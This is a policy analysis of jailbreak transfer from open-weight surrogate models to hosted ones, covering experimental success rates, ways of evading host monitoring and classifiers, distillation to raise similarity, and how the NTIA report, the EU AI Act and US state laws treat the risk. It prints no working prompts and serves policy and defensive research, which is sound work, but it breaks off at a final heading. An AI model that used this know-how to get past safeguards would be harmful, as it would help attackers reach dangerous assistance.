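# How rules on open-weight AI models treat jailbreaks that carry over to closed models

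## The route from an open model to a hosted one, and four questions for any rule

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, turns a prompt into a reply using billions of numbers called weights. Training on a vast number of examples sets the weights, which largely determine how the model behaves. Some developers post the weights online, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and alter them. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people reach the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). These models are called hosted, closed or proprietary, and the three terms mean the same thing here.

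Open-weight is a looser standard than open source. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries. Some companies offer both open and hosted models. OpenAI, best known for its hosted models, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the model's downloads at over 3 million a month.

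Open-weight and hosted models both come with safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets around these safeguards, and people keep finding new ones. Sometimes a jailbreak developed on an open-weight model also works on a different company's hosted model, which is usually called transfer. This makes it hard for anyone writing rules about open weights to decide whether a weakness in one company's hosted model counts as a risk of publishing another company's weights.

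### Why public weights help the search

Jailbreaks exist because safeguards are weaker than they look. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, describes safeguards as often brittle. A model that has learned to decline a harmful request will often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Developers train their models against known attacks, and attackers look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues mention a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

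Looking for a new attack on a hosted model is slow and conspicuous. Every attempt passes through the host's servers, where the company can limit the number of requests, spot a suspicious pattern and close the account. Nobody can do this with a downloaded copy, so a program can search day and night, limited only by the attacker's computing power. An attacker who has the weights can also use the model's internal numbers to tell whether a change of wording brought it closer to complying, whereas a hosted model usually returns little besides an answer or a refusal.

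The loss of visibility is permanent. A developer who releases weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate use, according to the *Background* chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Platforms can take a model down, but people who already have the files can pass them on.

Bengio and colleagues write only that malicious actors "may" be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. They add that such flaws are harder to find by running closed models alone, because the companies that run those models control and monitor their use. The only work they cite for this is a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. That is thin support for a claim about the models of 2026, though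 the mechanism is plausible. Models from different companies can share properties, as NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter notes, and these may include weaknesses.

An open-weight model used in this way is called a surrogate because it stands in for the hosted model while the attacker searches for a jailbreak. The host can't see that search, but the attacker must still send the finished jailbreak to the hosted model to get any help from it, which gives the host a chance to catch it. The host may also filter incoming and outgoing text in ways the surrogate did not, so a jailbreak that overcomes the surrogate's refusal training may still fail on the hosted model. A host that discovers the jailbreak can fix its model for every user at once, whereas the developer that published the surrogate (the releaser) can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

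Defenders can run the same private search. Researchers outside the big companies can use open weights to find unknown attacks and design protections against them. NTIA acknowledges this benefit in the same sentence as the danger. A rule that made surrogates scarcer would therefore also deprive hosts of some early warnings.

### Two risks that are easy to confuse with transfer

Most of what officials and researchers have written about misuse of open weights concerns a more direct problem, which is that people can strip the safeguards out of the open model itself. A short round of extra training (fine-tuning) on harmful examples is often enough. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands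 of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The person who wants the harmful help does not even need the skill to do this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a professional team can strip a model and re-release it for ordinary users to download. (Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.)

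When someone strips the safeguards from an open model, the harm comes from that model's own abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. That test is sensible for safeguard removal, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about transfer. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon could pass comfortably and still make a good surrogate, since the dangerous knowledge would come from the hosted model. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data, one of the more promising protections for open weights, has a similar limit. It restricts what a stripped model can explain, but it probably does little about a jailbreak aimed at another model whose training data wasn't filtered.

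Attackers can also use an open and a hosted model for different steps of one harmful task, without jailbreaking either. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that many malicious tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is harmful. A strong hosted model will do the hard part because nothing about it looks wrong, and a weak open model, which refuses less, can do the rest. In one experiment, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. The test set had 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the code both worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a hosted model from Anthropic, succeeded in none of the 300 cases on its own, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, succeeded in about 3 percent, while the two together succeeded in 43 percent.

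Some pairings made less of a difference. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, already succeeded in 24 percent of cases alone, and adding Opus raised that to 50 percent. The tasks were synthetic, the judge was itself a language model, and all of these systems are now old. But success generally rose with the quality of both models, and Jones and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models improved.

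Transfer and combined use differ in whether the hosted model's safeguards fail. In a transferred attack they do, so the model's developer has something to repair. In the combined-use experiments by Jones and colleagues, the safeguards worked as intended, and Opus never produced anything malicious. A law based on whether a hosted model resisted jailbreaks would therefore cover transfer but not combined use. A law based only on what an open model can do once someone has removed its safeguards would cover neither.

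### One case to put to every regime

Suppose a group downloads open-weight model A and develops a jailbreak for it on its own computers, where nobody else sees the attempts. The group then sends the jailbreak to hosted model B, which a different company developed and runs. The jailbreak transfers, and B gives the group help it should have refused. The group uses that help to cause serious harm.

In this case, B is the other company's own model, not a modified copy of A. The group never asks A to do any part of the harmful task, which rules out combined use, and never relies on a stripped version of A for help with that task. The case assumes that the jailbreak works on B, though a real attacker could not count on that. It leaves the size of the harm open because laws set different thresholds.

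Four questions bring out how a given law or guideline would handle this.

1. Does the text name this route? It may do so outright, or it may use words broad enough that a reader could apply them to the case, and the two are worth very different amounts to a company trying to work out its duties. The framework by Tse and colleagues is a good example. It lists four misuse risks of publishing weights: lost visibility, lower barriers for well-resourced attackers, tampering, and the loss of enforceable labels on AI-generated content. Transfer to another company's model is not on that list. A separate entry, about flaws that spread from an open model into the products built on it, does mention adversarial vulnerabilities, and a generous reader might try to stretch it to the test case. But nobody built B on A, so it is quite a stretch.

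2. Does the text attribute the risk to A's release, to B, or to both? The argument for A is that publishing its weights gave the group a private place to search, and that no one can undo the publication. The argument for B is that B gave the harmful help, that its developer chose the safeguards, and that only its developer could have blocked the request when it arrived. These arguments are compatible, and a regime could accept both. Bengio and colleagues call it unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. The test case is harder still, since the group might leave A's weights exactly as it found them.

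3. Against what baseline does the regime measure the risk? Many texts on open weights use marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible (NTIA turns the idea into a formal test with three conditions). If attackers already have plenty of good surrogates, publishing one more may add very little. Small additions can still build up over many releases, as Bengio and colleagues warn, even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

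4. Who must do what about it? A's releaser can act only before publication, or by delaying it. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a staged release: according to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came out only once the safety evaluations were complete. A releaser could use such a window to try A's jailbreaks on hosted models and warn their developers, if a rule or its own policy told it to. B's developer can act at any time, by testing B against attacks from public models, watching for them in use and closing the holes. A duty to assess risk also asks far less of either company than a duty to reduce it.

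The baseline can also be applied to B. Jones and colleagues argue that even a well-behaved hosted model could add considerable risk, because people can use it together with existing models. They want developers to keep testing throughout a model's deployment, since any new release from anyone could create a new danger. On that view, A's release gives B's developer a reason to test B again, regardless of how the law treats whoever released A.

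### Which regimes bind

The regimes differ in legal force, and a text that discusses the danger openly may impose no duty on anyone. NTIA's 2024 report is advice to the US government and does not bind developers. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter recommends against restricting the wide availability of model weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise calls its draft "voluntary guidelines". They are mainly for the companies that first develop a model, and they cover the additional misuse risk that a model introduces, which is again the marginal-risk baseline.

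The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its rules for providers of general-purpose models, the broad category that includes large language models, began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties to address systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to what such models can do. The AI Office can demand information, get access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a legal publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code that accompanies the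 Act as "a voluntary tool" for complying with it, so a company that declines the code must still comply with the Act.

Three US states have binding laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the Illinois audit provisions follow a year later.

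## What experiments show about attacks carried from open models to hosted ones

The test case assumes that the jailbreak works on hosted model B. Published figures for how often such jailbreaks work range from roughly zero to over 80 percent, depending on the kind of attack, the target and the age of the experiment. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the target answers. These rates are hard to compare across studies. Some researchers count one attempt per request, while others count a success if any of several dozen attempts works, and another language model usually judges the results.

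### The 2023 experiment

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by Zou and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite for the danger, used surrogates that are small by today's standards. They were two versions of the open model Vicuna, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and in one run also two versions of Guanaco in the same sizes. An automated search looked for a suffix, a string of odd-looking text that made the surrogates answer harmful requests when added to the end of them. The researchers then tried the suffixes on five hosted models, with 388 harmful requests that the search had not used.

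| Hosted model | Plain request | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The PaLM 2 figures make the attack look more effective than a single-reply test would, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

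GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because the surrogate, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's replies and was in some sense already a copy of it. The attacks rarely worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was part of the reason, and they still got Claude 2 to comply in some cases by adding a manual step. They also told the companies about the attacks before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working. The table is therefore good evidence that attacks could transfer to hosted models in 2023, but not of how often they do now.

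### Two studies that mostly failed to find it

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran the same kind of search on the same surrogates and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. The added effect, meaning the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, was inconsistent and averaged zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes did not carry over reliably even between the two sizes of Llama 2. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies resisted well, while models trained only to imitate good replies were usually easy to break.

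In tests on hosted models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the attack's success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave these results little weight, for reasons that apply to any outside test of a hosted model. The company may have patched the model against the attack without telling anyone, and outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions it uses. A low success rate could therefore reflect a patch rather than a failure to transfer.

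Meade and colleagues also used a stricter judge, a model trained to recognize harmful content, whereas earlier work had looked for stock phrases in the reply. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that weak judges in their own experiments often counted a reply as a success when the model had neither refused nor said anything harmful. Some of the older transfer rates are therefore probably too high.

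The other negative result concerns images. Many models now accept pictures along with text, and an attacker can search for a picture that makes the model comply. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested such pictures on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The pictures always jailbroke the models they were made for and almost never any other, even when the search covered eight models at once. Transfer was more successful between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some of their training data. The score for harmful and useful replies then rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, against 87.5 percent on the surrogate, the model the picture was made for. When the search used eight of these closely related models as surrogates, transfer was close to complete for most targets.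 No hosted model was among the targets, and Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable pictures doesn't prove that none exist. A later paper, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), attributes such failures to a search that fits the picture too closely to the surrogate.

### Newer attacks on newer targets

Suffixes of the 2023 kind work poorly on newer hosted models. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), suffixes from Llama 2 7B succeeded 3 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 6 percent on GPT-4 Turbo. An improved search in *TAO-Attack* (2026) raised the success rate to 82 percent on GPT-3.5, but rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

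Other kinds of attack transfer much better, even when developed on the same open model. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven attacks developed on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Zou-style suffixes succeeded 2.0 percent of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper's new attack succeeded 64.0 and 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers reused only prompts that had already worked on Qwen3-8B, so an attacker starting from scratch would probably do worse, but that can't explain such a large gap between the two attacks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible reason. In its tests, the success of suffixes depended heavily on the target, at under 3 percent on Llama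 models and over 90 percent on Vicuna and Mistral, while the success of attacks in readable language varied less between models.

In *JailBound*, the broadest recent test, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on one surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B, and sent them to 45 other models, nine of them hosted. The average success rate was 17.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9 percent on GPT-5.1 and 47.5 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures average two versions of the search, and the better version reached 21.3, 40.3 and 56.8 percent respectively. Newer models were not always safer, as the attacks succeeded less often on Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2 percent) than on Gemini 3 Pro.

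It's hard to know how much of this success is due to the surrogate. Wu and colleagues started each search from a prompt that was already a jailbreak attempt, and they report how often those starting prompts worked on their own for open models but not for hosted ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the starting prompts succeeded 21.4 percent of the time and the transferred attacks 41.2 percent. If hosted models behave similarly, about half of the reported success would have occurred without a surrogate, but that is a guess based on a different group of models.

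Other recent work also finds substantial transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a single open model worked "at high rates" on closed frontier models from a different family. In *SoK* (2026), a survey that also ran its own tests, the best-transferring attack averaged about 43 percent across models. Results vary a lot around such averages. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success depends on the particular request and suffix as well as on the model.

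### Does the surrogate need to be large or recent?

The open model used to develop an attack doesn't need to be large. Vicuna had at most 13 billion weights, Qwen3-8B has 8 billion, and Qwen2.5-14B has 14 billion. All of these run on hardware that a hobbyist can buy. An older model can also work, since Qwen2.5-14B came out in 2024, more than a year before the newest hosted models that Wu and colleagues used it against.

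A larger surrogate seems to help somewhat. *ContextualJailbreak* found that attacks from stronger open models often kept working on smaller ones, while its largest open target resisted most attacks from other models. It therefore recommends large open models as surrogates. *SoK* is consistent with this. Several of its attacks succeeded more often on the target than on the model they came from, as one would expect when a well-defended model serves as the surrogate for a weaker one.

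*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) gives the cleanest measurement of how a surrogate's size affects transfer. In its experiments, the attacker uses a surrogate to learn which of many known jailbreaks work best. Practising on Gemma 3 12B gave an 87 percent success rate on Gemma 3 27B, only 2 points lower than practising on the 27B model itself. Practising on the 4B version, a third the size of the 12B, still gave about 82 percent. But all three models are open and belong to one family, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a hosted target. There is no controlled measurement of the effect of a surrogate's age either, because researchers who use a newer surrogate usually change the attack and the target too.

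A rule that applies only above some threshold of size or training cost would miss many usable surrogates.

### Does similarity to the target matter?

Similarity probably matters a good deal, but knowing who made the two models is a poor way to judge it. Angell and colleagues have the best evidence. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion weights, and ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each. To measure similarity they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they listed the 100 others that a model represents internally in the most similar way, and then compared the lists from two models:

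similarity = neighbor pairs that both models share ÷ neighbor pairs that appear in either model

The score is 1 if the models group all the prompts identically and 0 if they agree on nothing. Because the prompts are harmless, it doesn't depend on how either model refuses. A jailbreak's strength was the average harmfulness score of ten replies from the surrogate. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was a good predictor for every highly similar pair, but also for some dissimilar pairs, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that jailbreaks won't transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

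Angell and colleagues then deliberately increased the similarity between models. In three pairs, they trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Jailbreaks transferred better in all three, even though the surrogates had never seen the targets' responses to harmful requests. This fits with Zou and colleagues' observation that their suffixes transferred best on average when the surrogates were Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs.

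If the same holds for hosted targets, a releaser can't control how good a surrogate its model will be. After release, an attacker could bring the model closer to a chosen target by training it on the target's answers to many innocent questions. The host would have trouble telling these questions apart from ordinary heavy use. But the distillation experiments used only open models as targets, so the size of the effect on a current hosted model is unknown.

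The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better between models from the same developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) matched hosted image-and-text models with open ones from the same company, such as Qwen-VL-Max with Qwen2-VL-7B and GLM-4V-Plus with GLM-4V-9B. Its matched set of surrogates did better than random pairings, but the set also included a pair from different organizations, GPT-4o with MiniGPT-4, so the result doesn't reflect shared developers alone. Meade and colleagues saw no reliable transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. In tests by Wu and colleagues, attacks from Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 41.9 percent of the time on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 44.4 percent of the time on Mistral 7B, which comes from a different company. They caution that their data can't show whether family resemblance causes transfer.

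The obvious test today would be to develop attacks on a company's current open model and try them on its current hosted one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a recent GPT model would be a good pair because so many people download gpt-oss-120b. There seems to be no published result for that pair.

### Compared with attacks that need no surrogate

An attacker can jailbreak a hosted model without using an open one. Some attacks refine a prompt by repeatedly querying the hosted model, and others use fixed templates that people have already written and shared. If these work as well as transferred attacks, access to an open model adds little to what an attacker can already do.

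Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, come closest to a fair comparison. They ran 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful requests, with a fixed number of attempts for each type of attack, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The table gives the best result for each type on each hosted model, so the two figures in a row may come from different attacks.

| Type of attack | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
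|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| Transferred from a surrogate | 15 | 16% | 44% |
| Fixed template, style of answer | 5 | 38% | 8% |
| Fixed template, disguised request | 36 | 98% | 60% |
| Prompt written by a language model | 80 | 87% | 17% |
| Plain request | 80 | 11% | 9% |

On GPT-4o, transferred attacks did much worse than the highest-scoring attacks. Those attacks had more attempts, but that can't fully explain the gap, because a template with only five attempts beat every transferred attack with fifteen. The results on Claude Sonnet 4 are less clear. One transferred attack scored 44 percent, behind only the best disguise template, while the other four did no better than the plain request. Luo and Han switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and neither model is current.

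*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* reports a similar result for PAIR, an attack that refines a prompt through queries. PAIR succeeded 36 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 28 percent on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 3 and 6 percent for the transferred suffixes. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to transfer attacks, since they mostly set old suffix attacks against stronger methods. No matched test has compared the newer attacks that transfer well, such as those on o4-mini, with query-only attacks on the same hosted model.

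The only evidence on the most recent hosted models comes from direct attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used two types of attack on three Anthropic models and found success rates of 2.72 percent for Fable 5, 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1, the newest. These are rates per attempt, so an attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. There are no results for transferred attacks on the same models to compare with these rates, so they can't show whether using a surrogate model would help.

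Success rates also leave out the surrogate's main attraction, which is privacy. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an automated query-only attack that is hard to stop in any single exchange but sets off many warning flags while the attacker is developing it. Working on a surrogate avoids those flags, but using fixed templates is nearly as discreet, since someone else has already developed them. The surrogate's advantage may therefore be narrow, and greatest when public templates no longer work and the host is watching closely enough to catch a long series of queries. None of these studies measured how often a host would have caught each kind of attacker, which a regulator would need to know to judge how much the privacy matters.

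### Hosted models behind separate classifiers

Most of the experiments so far tested a model's own refusals, or a hosted service whose other defenses the researchers couldn't see. Some companies now add classifiers, separate programs that read the request, the reply or both and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for a sample of prompts from people trying to break Anthropic's system. About 14 percent succeeded against safety training alone, 2 percent when an input classifier was added, and 0.5 percent with both input and output classifiers. The prompts did not come from a search on an open surrogate, so these results don't measure how well classifiers block transferred attacks.

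McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested transfer against a system they built with input and output classifiers. The system reduced the success of three existing attacks to zero on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. Their new attack succeeded 71 percent of the time when they could query the system and 33 percent when they developed it without access. But the target was a research system with published parts, and a company's private classifiers could be harder or easier to fool. Lin and colleagues found that a simpler defense, a filter on incoming instructions, cut the success of their transferable attack to about 11 percent.

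According to UK AISI, its query-only attack was the first automated one to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, which human attackers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours of attempts. The attack also beat GPT-5's input classifier. Anthropic has since described a newer design in *next generation constitutional classifiers*, with no universal jailbreak found at the time of writing. Its first stage monitors Claude's internal activity during a conversation. That could make it harder to rehearse attacks privately, because attackers can't practise against Claude's internals and a surrogate model from another company has different ones.

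Wu and colleagues may have run into classifiers on some of their hosted targets. They list deployment safeguards as one possible reason for the lower attack success rates on Claude, but they could not separate the safeguards' effect from that of the model's own training. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often attacks carried from a current open-weight model succeed against a current hosted product with known input and output classifiers. The hosts could measure this fairly easily by switching their own classifiers on and off and counting the attacks that get through.

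## The 2024 NTIA report on open model weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open model weights and then report on their risks, their benefits and the options for regulating them. NTIA, which is part of the department, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July.

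The order also limited the report to "dual-use foundation models". These models are trained on broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights). They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. In practice, NTIA treats 10 billion parameters as the lower limit, which matters a great deal for jailbreaks that carry over to closed models.

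NTIA found too little evidence to show that restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule out that they would be in the future. Part of the difficulty is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release may come only after its release. NTIA also thought that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question. It therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks, build up expertise it lacked at the time, and stay ready to act.

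### The sentence that names the route

One sentence in the public-safety chapter identifies the route in the test case. NTIA writes that experimenting with open weights often helps defenders but can also show attackers "new channels" for exploiting proprietary models. Its reasons are that people can tamper with an open model more easily and that a closed model may resemble it in some ways. The sentence appears among the risks of widely available weights, so NTIA counts transfer as a risk of publishing model A.

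But transfer is a minor point in the chapter. The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about how safeguards on hosted models, such as moderating user inputs, don't reliably work once people have the weights. The chapter then turns to the two dangers it examines at length, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. NTIA never estimates how often transfer works or how much harm it could do.

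Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA treats jailbreaking a closed model and using an open one as alternatives. It says, for example, that open models might attract people who can't jailbreak a closed one. It also wants research comparing the weapons risk from jailbreaking future closed models with the risk from augmenting open ones. That comparison makes sense for an attacker who picks one or the other, but the group in the test case needs both the open model, A, to develop the jailbreak and the closed model, B, to provide the help.

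NTIA may have had a good reason for saying so little about jailbreak transfer. In 2024 it judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with these weapons than people could already find on the internet. On that view, a transferred jailbreak could not have added much to the weapons risk, because it only unlocks what the model can already do. Hosted models have become far more capable since then, so the 2024 judgment is a poor guide to what a jailbreak could unlock today.

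### Note 41 and the experiment behind it

NTIA's only evidence for the sentence is one example in note 41, where it writes that a method for jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 also works on other models, such as GPT-4 and Claude. NTIA took the example from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues on when developers should hold weights back. The example originally comes from the 2023 suffix experiment by Zou and colleagues, but the details changed between that experiment and NTIA's note.

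| Account | Open models used | Hosted models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' transfer test | Vicuna, and in one run also Guanaco | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude, at very different rates |
| Seger and colleagues | Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 | GPT-4, Bard and Claude |
| NTIA, note 41 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 and Claude, as examples |

Seger and colleagues' wording is defensible as a description of the method, since Zou's team did try its search on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. But the suffixes in the main test on hosted models came from Vicuna and Guanaco. Note 41 omits Vicuna and so attributes the result to Llama 2, which was not used to generate the suffixes in that test.

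This matters because Llama 2, unlike Vicuna, was not trained on ChatGPT's replies, and Meta had given it much more safety training. Suffixes from Llama 2 rarely worked on GPT-4 in the later tests in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, and the original suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2. A reader of note 41 would wrongly conclude that an attack on a well-defended, independently built model had carried over to two competitors' products.

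The note overstates its example, but the sentence it supports is still true. Attacks developed on open models did work on some hosted models in 2023, and newer kinds of attack succeed much more often than the Llama 2 suffixes did. NTIA had better evidence available, since two of its other notes cite Zou and colleagues directly.

Seger and colleagues are more direct than NTIA, writing that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others". They list this as one of three ways that publishing weights makes misuse easier, along with removing filters and fine-tuning. But their paper is about highly capable models, and it argues for withholding some of them because of what those models could do if misused. Vicuna-7B was not highly capable even in 2023. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and what someone could add by modifying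 it, an assessment that a weak model would pass even if it made an excellent surrogate.

Seger and colleagues also argue that safeguards are much harder to get around when people can reach a model only through an API. This is true for fine-tuning and deleting filters, which require access to the model itself. It is less clearly true for jailbreaks that carry over from open models, since these get around the safeguards of closed ones.

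### Open models as tools against other models

A second passage, on cyberattacks, comes close to the test case. NTIA warns that attackers can use open models to exploit weak points in other AI systems by poisoning data (slipping harmful material into a model's training data), injecting prompts (hiding instructions in text the model will read) or extracting data.

The details are in note 60 of the full report, where NTIA lists three possible attacks on closed models:

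- flooding their training data with synthetic content
- stealing their weights and other proprietary information with generated "jailbreaking" prompts
- extracting personal data from models trained on private data

The item about stealing weights mentions jailbreaks but doesn't describe transfer. In that scenario, the attacker uses the open model to write prompts for the closed model, not to test them, and a hosted model could write such prompts too. The harm is also different, since the attacker wants the company's property, not help with something dangerous. A generous reading of the main text could cover testing jailbreaks on an open model, because a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability in another model, but the note is evidence against that reading.

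As evidence, NTIA cites a 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues on extracting training data from language models. If anything, the results are a slight reason not to assume that attacks transfer from open to closed models. Existing techniques extracted data from open models that had no safety training, but the team had to develop a new attack for ChatGPT.

### Three conditions for a marginal risk

Naming a risk is a long way from showing that it justifies a restriction. NTIA bases its policy advice on marginal risks, and a risk must meet three conditions to count as one:

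1. It differs in size between models with open weights and similar models with closed weights.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology and for AI models outside that definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from models whose weights will become available in the future, over and above the weights that are already out.

The test case easily satisfies NTIA's comparison with closed models. If A's developer had kept the weights private, the group would have had to practise while a host monitored it, and without A's internal numbers. It might still have found a jailbreak by querying A or B, but NTIA asks only whether open weights change the size of the risk, and publishing A's weights directly allowed the group to practise privately and without limit.

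The condition that compares a model with smaller ones is much harder to meet. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it arises differently from dual-use foundation models than from models outside the definition. Good surrogates can be small. Qwen3-8B, for instance, is below the 10-billion-parameter threshold. A surrogate of any size can also fall outside the definition, because it doesn't need to be good at dangerous tasks. Larger surrogates seem to help somewhat, so a big new release might still meet the condition by a small margin, but nobody has measured that margin on a hosted target.

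Other technology makes this condition even harder to meet. Published jailbreak templates are just text, and if one of them works on a closed model, an open surrogate model of any size gives an attacker little extra help.

NTIA doesn't apply the size limit strictly, though. It finds that open models increase the marginal risk of sexual abuse images of children and of intimate images made without consent. One of its main examples is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model with 860 million parameters. It also says that capable biological design tools of any size belong in the discussion. It concedes that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, since Llama 3 8B beats the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA could have made the same exception for small surrogate models, but it probably didn't because the evidence was weaker. Investigators had already documented a sharp rise in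 abuse images, while the case for jailbreak transfer rested on one footnote.

Even with an exception for small models, A would still have to be compared with weights that are already public. NTIA reasons that nobody can "un-release" a model, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out, and makes sense only if those models would add substantially to the risk. Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen3-8B and many other possible surrogates are already on people's computers. If A is one more model of the same kind, stopping its release would hinder an attacker very little.

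A new release could still add risk if it resembled a current hosted model more closely than older surrogates do, or if hosts had learned to block attacks from the older ones. The experiments on similarity make the first possibility plausible. But a regulator would need a measured difference between the new model and the best surrogate already available, and there doesn't seem to be one for any recent release. Based on the evidence available in 2024 or now, I would expect most new open models not to meet this condition.

 

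NTIA says, however, that the comparison with existing weights matters most for policies that would restrict release. A government could therefore pay for research on jailbreak transfer, or ask hosts to test for it, without first showing that the next open model would increase the risk. NTIA also warns against reading the marginal-risk test as permission to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

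### The same research helps defenders

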